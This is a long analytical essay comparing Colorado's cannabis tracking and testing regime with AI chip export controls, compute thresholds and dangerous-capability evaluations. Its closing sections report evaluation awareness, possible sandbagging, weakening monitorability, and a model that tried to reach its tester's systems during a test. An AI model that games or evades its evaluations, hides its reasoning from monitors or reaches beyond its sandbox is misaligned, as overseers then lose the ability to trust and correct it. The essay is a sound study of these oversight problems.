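The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him during technical discussions that of course they could do it. They never put that in writing, and Foster is a sponsor of the bill, so his account is not decisive. But researchers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 chips, using ordinary cloud servers as landmarks.

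The industry has a fair point about the time and cost of new hardware, which takes two or three years to design. But James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, replies that Nvidia's processors already contain the necessary key, so only the chip's built-in software needs updating. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, estimated that the update might cost less than $1 million and take as little as six months.

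The institute also estimated that the scheme would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. That is very little compared with the $4.6 billion that a single customer reportedly spent.

Nvidia's deeper worry is that foreign buyers will not trust a chip that reports to the US government. Chinese authorities have already questioned the company about the security of its processors, and it answered that they contain no "kill switches" or back doors. Timing a signal requires neither, reveals only a rough distance and exposes none of the data on the chip. A government buying computers for its own ministries could still reasonably fear that a later update would do more. Such buyers could turn to Huawei, though its chips are well behind Nvidia's.

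Another objection is that tracking makes sense only while the US government wants to keep chips from China, as Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said in 2025. In January 2026 the Commerce Department relaxed its policy on some chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review, though Congress has since moved the other way.

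### Rented computing power

A company that cannot buy chips can rent time on them, and even a perfect location check would not detect this because the chips stay where their owner said they were. Megaspeed supplied Alibaba and other Chinese companies this way from data centres in Southeast Asia. Such renting was generally legal as long as neither the chips' owner nor its parent company was headquartered in China.

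Chinese companies use foreign cloud computing power equal to about 1 million H100s in 2026, which may reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade site's summary of a South China Morning Post report. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips make up almost half of China's AI computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* names these two sources as the main reasons estimates of the total vary so widely, and describes its own estimate as accurate only to within a factor of ten.

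*US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US officials began to map the rentals in the summer of 2026, after a Chinese model called Kimi K3 drew attention to them. A new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if the sender knows they will go into a data centre supplying "significant" computing power to a Chinese company. The rule also covers companies based in Macau or any country under a US arms embargo, and subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is based in one of these places. It exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media use.

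Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as a total processing performance above 12,000,000, at one data centre or across several that work as a unit. The score multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. A chip doing 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 1,000 × 16, or 16,000, so the threshold equals 750 such chips. At 35% utilisation, they would need about 12 years to perform 10^26 operations. The rule therefore covers far smaller users than any threshold for frontier training would.

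Its obvious weak point is that a customer could rent 700 chips in each of many separate data centres. That would be a poor way to train one large model, because the chips in a training run have to exchange results constantly over fast connections. But it would work well enough for running a finished model, because each request can go to a different data centre.

The rule also applies after a chip is sold. If an overseas data centre begins serving a Chinese company above the limit, its owner or operator needs a licence, even one that played no part in the original export. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Months before the rule, the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) described this kind of control as a shift from blocking shipments to managing the use of computing power over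 time. This shift makes the export-control agency's work much more like the Division's, with continuing duties and a need for repeated inspection.

Under the same rule, exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence because of the risk of diversion, with an exception for American-owned companies that meet reporting conditions. Sellers and data centres everywhere must investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership. This know-your-customer check has the same purpose as Colorado's requirement that cannabis applicants disclose everyone with a financial interest.

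A company's formal ownership can hide who finances it. Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as security. Reporters who visited Megaspeed's Singapore office in 2025 found two employees. Grunewald notes that in most alleged smuggling cases a little-known company orders far more chips than it has any clear use for.

As a remedy modeled on Colorado's production tiers, a chip seller could limit a new customer's first order and ask for evidence of real tenants before filling the next. This idea is an inference from the two sets of cases, and none of the chip rules described here includes it.

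Chinese companies can still rent Nvidia chips in data centres in the United States, where the chips never cross a border. The Commerce Department has allowed this under both Biden and Trump, according to *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026). A rule the department proposed in January 2024 would have required American cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities and report any who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The November 2026 rule instead places requirements on exports and overseas data centres.

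The new rule also doesn't track model weights. It removed the export category for them that the Biden administration had created in January 2025 as part of a wider scheme that the government never enforced. A developer could train a model lawfully in one country and then send it to another in an afternoon.

### What a complete chip record would leave out

Colorado's record could balance to the last pound while shops sold oil made from hemp. The same test for AI is to assume a register with none of the faults above, which lists every chip, records each one's location and meters its work. The table shows how much such a register would reveal about each way of gaining a dangerous capability, as inferred from how the methods work.

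| Source of the capability | What a complete chip register shows |
|---|---|
| A large training run | The run, its size and the chips' owner |
| Rented chips | The work, but the customer only if the provider checks and reports |
| Better algorithms | A run that looks too small to matter |
| Model distillation | A small run, with no sign of the larger model behind it |
| More computing at the time of use | Busy chips, which look like ordinary service to customers |
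| Copied weights | Nothing about the copying |

Model distillation is the closest parallel to inversion. A developer with 1,000 of the chips used in the earlier example could spend ten days training a small model on a stronger model's answers. That training would take about 3 × 10^23 operations, or 0.3% of the 10^26 threshold. The new model would then go on sale with a compute record that does not account for what it can do, much as the hemp oil went on sale with the METRC history of a plant it did not come from.

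Unlike the manufacturer who used hemp, the developer may not need to make false entries, because a compute register does not record what a model learned from another model's answers.

Using more computing power to run a model raises its capability without further training. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of breaking into a particular computer system on each independent attempt. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.99^n, which is 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. The attacker does not need to judge the attempts, since a break-in either works or fails. Repeated attempts help less on tasks where success is hard to recognise or where the model makes the same mistake every time.

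Evidence from the product can sometimes fill gaps in tracking. In November 2026 researchers reported finding the fingerprints of Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips in Chinese AI models, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026). These fingerprints resemble the solvent that a laboratory found in Colorado's vapes, because both are traces of how a product was made. But a fingerprint identifies the kind of chip, not how the developer got access to it, and the developer could have rented it lawfully.

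### The case for and against compute thresholds

The most persistent problem for a fixed threshold is that algorithms keep improving. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. If the halving time is h months, a capability that needs C operations today will need C × 2^(−t/h) after t months. The table applies this formula to a capability that now takes 10^26 operations, and shows how long a capability that takes ten times as many would stay above the 10^26 threshold.

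| Halving time | Compute needed after 1 year | After 3 years | Time for 10^27 to fall to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 1.9 × 10^25 | 6.8 × 10^23 | 17 months |
| 8 months | 3.5 × 10^25 | 4.4 × 10^24 | 27 months |
| 14 months | 5.5 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 47 months |

These figures probably make the threshold look better than it is. The estimate is based on the main stage of training, so it leaves out much of the recent gain from later refinement, model distillation and extra computing when a model is used. It also ends in 2023, and the rate may have changed since.

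The same trend would undermine Colorado's exemption for six home-grown plants. If yields doubled every eight months, six plants would produce as much after three years as 136 do today, and the legislature would have to rewrite the exemption or accept a large unlicensed industry.

Thresholds are useful because they let a regulator act before a model exists. A developer knows its chips and training schedule in advance, while nobody can test a model that has not finished training. New capabilities have also tended to appear first in the largest models, which few companies can afford to train, so a high threshold covers the companies most likely to encounter a new danger first. If training efficiency kept improving at its historic rate, the regulator would then have about two years to prepare before developers below the threshold could match a model trained with ten times that much computing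 power. It would have almost no time if the model had only just crossed the threshold.

However, a fixed computing threshold would protect the public from each capability only for a while, and lowering it to keep up would bring in more companies each year. A 33-day run of 10^26 operations needs 100,000 chips, or about $3.4 billion of equipment at the average price of Megaspeed's purchases. If the computing needed for the same capability halves every eight months, then after three years it would take 4.4 × 10^24 operations, which needs 4,400 chips and about $150 million of equipment. Many universities, banks and medium-sized technology companies could raise that sum, so an agency that kept lowering the threshold would soon have more sites than it could inspect.

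## How well did Colorado's tests measure what was sold?

METRC records where a package of cannabis has been, but only a laboratory test can show what is in it. Testing should catch the hemp oil that tracking misses, as well as cannabis contaminated with mould or pesticide, but it has often missed both. Most of the cannabis processed in recent years was not tested for pesticides, and some companies sent laboratories cleaner samples than the goods they sold. Even when the THC figure on the label is accurate, it is a poor guide to harm.

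### What the laboratories test

The licensed laboratories are private companies. Their potency tests measure THC and a few related compounds, and the list of contaminants they check for has grown.

| Test | What it detects | When it became compulsory |
|---|---|---|
| Potency | THC and related compounds | 2014 |
| Microbes | Yeast, mould, salmonella, E. coli | By 2016 |
| Residual solvents | Chemicals left over from making concentrates | By 2016 |
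| Pesticides | Residues above a set limit | August 2018 |
| Mycotoxins | Poisons that some moulds produce | By late 2019 |
| Heavy metals | Arsenic, lead and others | After late 2019 |
| Water activity | Moisture that lets mould grow | July 2021, for flower and trim |
| Methylene chloride | A toxic solvent used to turn hemp into THC | Planned for July 2026, then delayed |

Most of the dates up to 2019 come from articles in Cannabis Business Times, and the 2021 date is from the Colorado Marijuana Enforcement Division's *Implementation of New Testing Rules* (2021).

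A grower whose flower fails the microbe test can treat it and have it retested. Under the Colorado Marijuana Enforcement Division's *Implementation of New Testing and Decontamination Rules* (2021), the treated batch must pass two retests for whatever it failed, plus tests for water activity and mycotoxins. The mycotoxin test matters because killing mould does not remove the toxins it has already made.

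The company that makes the product chooses the sample and pays for the test. Under draft rules published by the Colorado Secretary of State (2020), a "designated test batch collector", who is an owner or someone else the business names, takes small portions of the batch and combines them on camera. Paying per test gives growers a reason to combine harvests. Cannabis Business Times gives the example of a hypothetical company growing two strains, which can combine both in one test and pay one fee but puts the entire harvest at risk if the test fails.

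Outsiders have sometimes struggled to get products independently tested, in one case because of the tracking rules. In a letter that CBS News published, the Division refused to let a licensed laboratory test a product from outside the licensed chain, because "chain of custody is the hallmark of inventory accountability".

Companies with a good record can test much less. Cannabis Business Times described the early version of this arrangement, process validation, in 2016. A grower tested every harvest for four to six weeks and, if they all passed, did not have to test for contaminants again until the following year. Process validation later became the Reduced Testing Allowance. According to *New Colorado Cannabis Testing Requirements Are Now Effective* (Meehan, 2024), companies must test every batch unless they have earned the allowance. They also have to sign an attestation and pay a fee.

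A few passed tests are weak evidence that a grower's product will be clean all year. If pesticide contaminates one in ten of a grower's batches at random, the chance that six in a row pass is 0.9^6, or 53%, so the grower would earn the exemption more often than not. The real chance may be higher, because growers know which weeks count toward the exemption and can put off spraying until those weeks are over.

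### Tests that nobody ran

In October 2026 the state auditor released *Marijuana Consumer Safety* (performance audit 2553P), which found that nearly 75% of the marijuana processed from 2023 through 2025 had avoided pesticide tests. According to Osher, the auditors blamed both the Division's inconsistent oversight and loose state rules.

For about three-quarters of the supply, customers had no pesticide result for what they bought and relied on the grower's care or past record. Some growers could lawfully skip tests, and an untested batch may be clean, so the 75% doesn't measure cheating or contamination.

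Untested cannabis is probably less clean than tested cannabis. A Denver Post article republished by SC Labs, a testing company, reported that investigators had fined 41 companies over five years for failing to complete required tests. In several cases, investigators found unsanitary conditions, such as mould on the walls and ceilings, and believed the company had avoided testing because of them. Companies that expect to fail a test gain the most by skipping it, so the pass rate among tested batches probably overstates how clean the market is.

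Colorado had no plan in force to test for methylene chloride, the solvent in the Ware Hause vapes, until 2026, although 24 of the country's 43 regulated cannabis markets required such a test. The laboratory that found it in 2024 was not legally required to test for it. According to ProPublica, a whistleblower told the Division in October 2023 that Ware Hause was converting hemp. The Division warned the public in June 2024, about two months after the laboratory's call.

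In a court filing in April 2025, the Division said it saw no reason to require a test for methylene chloride because the chemical was already banned. This argument is weak because nobody can see the chemical, so enforcing the ban depends on checking for it. The Division later agreed to require the test, but gave laboratories until July 2026 to prepare.

Osher (2026) reported in *Colorado Marijuana Company Voluntarily Recalls Dozens of Contaminated Products* that the rule was still not in force in late September. By then the vape manufacturer StayCon had recalled 49 products containing the solvent, some of which had reached shops more than a year and a half earlier. The owner of the laboratory that found the solvent said he had told the company and the state six weeks before the recall. On the day Osher's article appeared, the state issued an advisory about contaminated vapes, presumably the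 recalled ones, sold at more than 400 stores, according to Blyn (2026) in *State officials issue Health and Safety Advisory for contaminated marijuana vaporizers*.

The two newsrooms' investigation found that the Division takes more than seven months on average to issue a safety advisory after learning that a product may be unsafe. The auditors found that unsafe products had stayed on shelves for as long as three years. *Colorado Regulators Under Fire For Delays In Warning Public* (Osher and Wyloge, 2026) quotes a critic who pointed out that many people have already used the product by the time a bulletin appears.

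Even a failed test does not always stop a sale. A batch from Arkansas Valley Organics failed its mould and yeast test, but three shops sold it from 11 February to 23 April 2026, according to Westword's *Colorado Issues Eleventh Marijuana Recall of 2026* (2026). The failure should have been on the package's METRC record, so the state presumably had the information to block the sales.

### Samples picked to pass

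Testing every batch would not help if the sample differed from the product sold. The Division concluded that Ware Hause's samples did not represent the vapes it sold. In 2024 the state found two dozen cases of companies breaking the testing rules, often by submitting something other than what they sold or by treating the sample with unauthorised chemicals. "Sample adulteration is a common violation," the Division's Kyle Lambert told a policy forum in February 2026, according to ProPublica.

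According to an analysis by the Denver cannabis company Ripple, half of Colorado's 135 final enforcement actions from the start of 2023 to early 2026 involved problems with self-sampling and testing. Ripple's chief executive, Justin Singer, called the usual penalty "a $15,000 slap on the wrist". Nobody knows how many companies cheat without being caught, so these cases are better evidence of what investigators look for than of how common cheating is.

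The obvious remedy is to have someone else collect the sample, and twenty-six states and the District of Columbia require laboratory staff to do it. In 2025 Mammoth Farms, a large grower, sued to make Colorado do the same. The Division's lawyers replied that state employees could not collect samples because the law barred them from possessing controlled substances. They did not explain why private laboratories couldn't do it. The judge dismissed the case on procedural grounds. That October, the Division's own staff began collecting cannabis from shops for a separate testing programme.

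In January 2026 the Division said it was considering independent sampling, using either licensed laboratory staff or outside samplers with state credentials. A laboratory director told the February forum that samplers should work under video surveillance and drive vehicles with GPS trackers. Manufacturers warned that customers would pay for the change. Stephen Cobb, co-owner of a manufacturer, said California had scandals even with independent sampling and fixed them only when regulators stepped in.

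Cobb's objection is a good one. Independent sampling would stop manufacturers from doctoring the sample, but they would still be the laboratory's customers and could take their business to a more lenient one. Colorado Politics (2025) reports that laboratories in the state may develop their own testing methods and that products with more THC sell for more. Singer says a company that only wants to pass can buy a test for $120.

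### What buyers found on the shelf

Buying products from shops avoids the sampling problem, because the manufacturer does not know which package a tester will pick. The Denver Gazette and ProPublica bought their 14 vapes this way in August and September 2025. Laboratories tested them for delta-8 and delta-10 THC, variants that often form when a manufacturer converts CBD, and for solvents that cannabis producers do not normally use (Osher and Wyloge, 2026, *We Tested Vapes in Colorado for Signs of Hemp*). Three vapes showed signs of hemp, and a fourth contained a solvent often used to process it.

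The solvent alone is weak evidence of hemp, since StayCon blamed its own contamination on a flavouring. The tests could also have missed some hemp, because well-purified oil may contain little trace of it. The dispensaries were all in the Denver area, so they may not represent the rest of the state.

In November 2024 Ripple's staff bought 15 packs of flower, five each of bud, pre-rolled joints and shake (loose fragments), and sent them unmarked to a licensed laboratory. According to MJBizDaily's *Colorado cannabis operator’s testing experiment yields damning pesticide, microbial and potency results* (2025), 12 of the 15 were outside the 15% margin of error that Colorado allows on THC labels. On average the labels listed 34.2% more THC than the laboratory found. Four products also had more coliform bacteria, a possible sign of faecal contamination, than Colorado allows in hemp. The state does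 not require a specific coliform test for cannabis.

Ripple's staff bought the brands they would normally buy rather than a random sample, and the company was campaigning for stricter testing. Its results are therefore weaker evidence than a random sample of 15, which would contain 12 or more wrong labels less than 2% of the time if half of all labels were wrong. Ripple also relied on one laboratory, and if that laboratory's readings were too low, accurate labels would look inflated.

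Peer-reviewed studies support the general finding but suggest a lower rate. Schwabe and colleagues (2023), in *Uncomfortably high*, tested 23 samples of flower from ten Colorado dispensaries and found that about 70% had at least 15% less THC than labeled. *Accuracy of labeled THC potency across flower and concentrate cannabis products* (2025) covers 277 products from 52 dispensaries in 19 Colorado counties. About 43% of the flower in that sample was outside the 15% margin, compared with 4% of the concentrates.

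Labels on concentrates are probably more accurate because oil mixes evenly, whereas buds from a single plant can differ a lot. But natural variation would make labels too low about as often as too high, so it cannot explain why Ripple's labels were so consistently inflated. A grower who sends the laboratory the best-looking buds would produce that pattern, and so would a laboratory that inflates its results.

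Colorado's own shelf tests could give a better answer. From October 2025 to January 2026, Division staff were to collect products from shops in the packaging a customer would receive, for the state health department's reference laboratory to test. Cannabis Science and Technology's *Colorado Cannabis Safety First* (2025) explains that shops supplied the products for free but did not have to pay for the tests. If a product failed, the Division would use the tracking system to quarantine the rest of its batch.

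The programme tested flower, joints, concentrates, vapes and edibles for contamination, but it checked THC against the label only for concentrates, vapes and edibles, leaving out flower, where the academic studies had found most of the mislabelling. The health department was due to publish a detailed report within 90 days of finishing, or by about the end of April 2026. In their October audit, the state auditors still found that the Division had done too few random checks at dispensaries.

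A permanent programme would be fairly cheap. Ripple estimated that a reference laboratory testing 550 samples a month would cost $413,470 to set up and $802,192 a year to run, which is about $122 a sample in running costs. Singer says a company pays almost exactly that for an easy pass.

### Does THC content predict harm?

Even an accurate THC figure leaves out much of what a customer needs to know, as Colorado learned from edibles. Smoked cannabis takes effect within minutes, but eaten cannabis can take an hour or more, and its effects last longer. In March 2014, ten weeks after the first shops opened, a 19-year-old visitor to Denver ate one piece of a cannabis cookie, as a shop clerk had advised, felt nothing, and ate the rest within about an hour. He died in a fall from a balcony a few hours later, according to a 2015 report by the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

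The cookie contained 65 milligrams of THC, or about six servings. The shop had explained the servings, but he could not tell from the number how long to wait. From February 2015 Colorado required manufacturers to mark or wrap each 10-milligram serving separately, which made it harder to eat several by mistake.

Hospital records show how much the method of use matters. *Acute Illness Associated With Cannabis Use, by Route of Exposure* (Monte et al., 2019) examined visits to the emergency department of a large Colorado hospital. Between 2014 and 2016, edibles accounted for 10.7% of the visits attributable to cannabis but only 0.32% of the THC sold in the state, about a 33-fold difference. Inexperienced users, and home-made edibles missing from the sales figures, could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

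Concentrates contain far more THC than flower but don't always have a stronger effect. Bidwell and colleagues (2020) tested 121 regular users before and after they used dispensary cannabis at home. Some used flower with 16% or 24% THC, and others used concentrates with 70% or 90%. The concentrate users had more THC in their blood, but the two groups were about equally impaired. Regular users may build up tolerance or take less of a stronger product, but a teenager trying a concentrate for the first time might do neither.

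People who want to restrict concentrates worry more about lasting harm, particularly psychosis. Di Forti and colleagues (2019) found that daily users of cannabis with at least 10% THC in Europe and Brazil had nearly five times the odds of a psychotic disorder compared with people who had never used cannabis. But most flower in Colorado's shops is also above 10%, so the finding does little to show whether concentrates are worse than flower. People prone to psychosis may also be more likely to seek out strong cannabis.

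Colorado legislators have not settled the argument. A 2025 bill, SB25-076, would have limited dispensary purchases, but a committee postponed it indefinitely. The bill would have cost the state more than $14 million a year in tax revenue over its first two years, and an industry executive told Westword that cannabis companies could not have afforded it after a three-year recession.

THC content remains useful for comparing two products of the same kind, such as two chocolate bars, but it works badly across different kinds of product. Legislators keep returning to it because a laboratory can measure it and a statute can limit it. Training compute appeals to AI regulators for similar reasons.

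### The Division's defence, and the changes that stalled

The Colorado Marijuana Enforcement Division rejects the claim that it does not enforce the rules. In a 2025 bulletin to the industry, *Marijuana Enforcement Division Priorities & Testing Program*, it called Ripple's work a "claimed 'testing study'" and said it was reviewing the material. A spokesperson told MJBizDaily that Ripple had run tests Colorado did not require and had failed to mention that the state did require pesticide and microbe tests. She also said the Division had investigated about 2,628 licences in 2024, with 160 investigations into product safety, and had visited Ripple at least five times since 2020. Singer says his company has not had a food safety inspection since 2022.

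The Division also points out that the state health department audits every laboratory each year and that it updates the testing rules almost annually. In 2025 it issued 17 safety advisories, according to Marijuana Moment. This shows that the Division has been active, but not whether the products on sale match their certificates. Seventeen advisories could mean that contamination is rare or that the Division seldom finds it.

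In April 2026 two Democratic state senators, Marc Snyder and Kyle Mullica, introduced SB26-161. According to the Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Modernize Regulation of Cannabis-Related Products* (2026), the bill would have moved testing from the Division to the health department, whose new reference laboratory would have set the standards and tested products from shops. Companies would have tested products when they were ready for sale instead of at various earlier stages, and the public would have been able to look up test results and reports of illness online.

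The bill would also have taxed THC directly. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-161* (2026) sets a rate of 1.2 cents per milligram for edibles and 0.4 cents for inhaled products, which would have made inflated labels more expensive. An eighth of an ounce of flower (3.5 grams) with 20% THC contains 700 milligrams, so the tax would be $2.80. Overstating the THC by 34% would add about 95 cents, which might not deter a company if customers pay several dollars more for stronger flower.

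The excise tax on growers would have fallen from 15% of the price to $1 a pound, which would have removed any tax advantage in recording a sale at a penny.

Adam Foster, the chief legal officer of the dispensary company Silver Stem Cannabis, objected that the sponsors were rushing too many changes through in the last three weeks of the session. He wanted legislators to wait for the results of the shelf tests, according to MJBizDaily's *How Colorado is cracking down on unreliable cannabis lab test results* (2026). His objection to the timing was reasonable, since Snyder had taken over the bill late, after its original sponsor resigned from the legislature in February, and said he needed more time to consult people (ArcaMax, 2026). On 28 April, 13 days after introducing the bill, the sponsors asked the Senate finance committee to postpone it indefinitely, and the committee agreed 8–0.

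That left reform to the Division. Lambert had said in February that he expected it to take up specific proposals on independent sampling that summer. The Colorado Department of Revenue's *Marijuana Enforcement Division 2026 Regulatory Agenda* also lists a revision of the contaminant-testing rule. The hearing is expected in the autumn, but the methylene chloride test was supposed to start in July.

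## How well can a model's dangerous capabilities be measured?

Colorado's laboratories agree on what THC is and can measure it in milligrams, even if the amount is a poor guide to harm. People who test AI models for dangerous abilities have no agreed quantity to measure. In a capability evaluation, they give a model tasks that resemble parts of a harmful project, record how many it completes, and judge whether the result is worrying. The value of the evaluation depends on choices that a cannabis laboratory seldom has to make.

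### From a set of tasks to a verdict

An evaluator chooses the tasks, the help the model gets, the scoring method, and the score that counts as dangerous. ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, shows how these choices work together. Anthropic ran it on Claude Mythos 5.1 before releasing the model in September 2026, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives the design and results.

The tasks use 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model gets a faulty copy of the software, with its defences working, and the patch that fixes it. The model has 300 turns to write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to take control of the software. It attempts each flaw ten times, and in five of those attempts the testing software prompts it to continue whenever it stops early. Anthropic switches off its safeguards to measure what the underlying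 model can do.

A run can earn up to 16 marks, in tiers from crashing the software to running any code the attacker likes. A program awards the marks and replays each exploit with the computer's memory arranged differently, so the model can't pass by reusing a number that worked once. Mythos 5.1 averaged 11.80 marks when left alone and 12.61 when told to persist. It took full control in 222 of the 410 runs, or 54%.

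Anthropic then had to turn these numbers into a level of risk. Its framework puts a model in Tier 1 if it gives real help with known attack methods but needs people to complete a large operation. A Tier 2 model would run whole operations by itself and invent new methods. Anthropic put Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1 and said it was getting closer to Tier 2. Because the tiers describe real operations, staff have to judge how much a score on one piece of browser software reveals about a model's ability to carry them out.

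Some evaluations test whole operations. The security firm Irregular tested Beam, a model from the company Reflection, on both single tasks and longer scenarios. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam succeeded on 43% to 60% of the single tasks, depending on the category, but completed none of the longer scenarios. Irregular concluded that the model did not materially change the threat from hackers.

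The chance of failure accumulates over many steps, which could explain much of that gap. Suppose that an operation needs ten steps, that each succeeds independently with probability p, and that the attacker gets no second tries. The whole operation then succeeds with probability p^10, which is 0.6% if p is 60%, 35% if p is 90% and 82% if p is 98%. Raising the single-task success rate from 90% to 98% therefore more than doubles the share of operations that succeed. A regulator should watch single-task scores even while models complete no full scenarios.

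### Biology on a screen and at the bench

Anthropic sets two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with a basic science education make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic harm. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon of this kind. Anthropic uses five automatically graded tests as evidence and states what score it would consider notable on each.

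| Test | Notable result | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the steps to obtain a virus (two tasks) | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | At least 0.221, the experts' average | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA that passes suppliers' safety screening | Meets every criterion for all 10 viruses | 1 of 10 |
| Designing RNA sequences from laboratory data | Better than three-quarters of 57 human participants | Better |
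| Predicting which altered virus shells will assemble | Better than a standard protein model | Better |

Mythos 5.1 got a notable result on four of the five, but the scores did not settle whether it had reached CB-1 or CB-2. Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1 as a precaution, and adds safeguards. For CB-2, Anthropic relied heavily on experts who had tried to plan attacks with the model's help and rated that help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemistry experts thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. Reviewers also found few new ideas, and doses and yields that were guesses. Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of CB-2.

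A similar exercise on Mythos 5.2, released in November, gave slightly better results. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's finding that no team's plan had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. He agrees that the model had not reached CB-2 but asks what number would have changed the verdict. That is a fair question, since Colorado's growers can look up the pesticide limits before a test, even though those limits may be too high or too low.

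All of these tests took place on screens or in discussion, but Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested beginners in a laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters off. The tasks used a harmless virus to model the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff assessed the results without knowing which group each participant was in.

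Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%, so they had far fewer successes to compare than they needed. The result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. The AI group did better at growing cells (69% against 55%) and got further through most of the procedures. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is good evidence against a huge effect, but it doesn't show whether AI had a modest effect or none.

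The results were very different for computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The most likely reason for the difference is that laboratory work takes practised manual skill, which a chatbot can't supply. Both experiments used models from mid-2025, and stronger ones were already on sale when the results appeared in February 2026.

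### Tests that developers skip

Most of the cannabis processed in Colorado from 2023 to 2025 was not tested for pesticides. Nobody outside the AI companies could calculate the share of models that go untested for dangerous capabilities, because developers also build models they never sell. For example, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers two models, called only Model 1 and Model 2, that the company has no plans to release publicly.

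Developers also use models internally before releasing them. Anthropic's staff used Mythos 5.1 extensively in their own research during the weeks before its release, and Anthropic gives this experience as its main reason for believing that the model couldn't replace them. Such experience is probably better evidence than any test, but a licence that applied only at release would have come too late to prevent an accident in those weeks.

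Testers may also examine a version that differs from the one on sale. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, observed an early version of Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, before Anthropic released the model on 9 November. In the biology exercises for Mythos 5.1, experts generally used an earlier version without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. This was reasonable, since the finished model would have refused to take part. But Anthropic suspects that some of the weaknesses it counted as evidence against the model reaching CB-2 were worse in that version, so the finished model may be a little more capable than the experts found.

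The gaps are more serious for a model that anyone may download. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers an open coding model and rates its cybersecurity risk as moderate. The evaluators did not retrain the model for attacks or test it against a realistic company network with active defenders. They acknowledge both omissions and plan to add the retraining test. Retraining is among the first things a criminal with a copy of the weights could try, so that test would probably have been the most informative.

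### Tests that developers and models can distort

An AI developer, like a Colorado cannabis producer, has some control over what the tester sees. It decides which version of a model an outside evaluator receives and, unless the law requires otherwise, which evaluator to ask. The grading can also lack independence. In ExploitGym, another cybersecurity test in Anthropic's system card, a second check determines whether an exploit used the intended flaw, and Anthropic had each model perform this check on its own work.

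A model can also distort a test by recognising that it is being tested. Anthropic's audits found more signs of this recognition in Mythos 5.2 than in three earlier models, according to cheema's LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). cheema criticises Anthropic for saying little about how recognition changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

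The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, has similar worries. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that overseers commonly have one AI model review another's actions and written reasoning, which works less well if the model under review can control what its reasoning reveals.

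When a model recognizes that it is being tested, this distorts evaluations of its behavior more than evaluations of its capabilities. It may behave better than usual, but it can't write an exploit that is beyond its abilities. The risk in a capability evaluation is that the model deliberately underperforms. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no case of this, though skillful underperformance would be hard to detect.

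High scores can also mislead, because models cheat. UK AISI built a monitor to count cheating attempts in its tests, and treats the count as a minimum because the monitor may miss some. In one cybersecurity test, which a set-up mistake had made impossible, the model wrote a program, ran it on an outside internet service and tried to reach the institute's own testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

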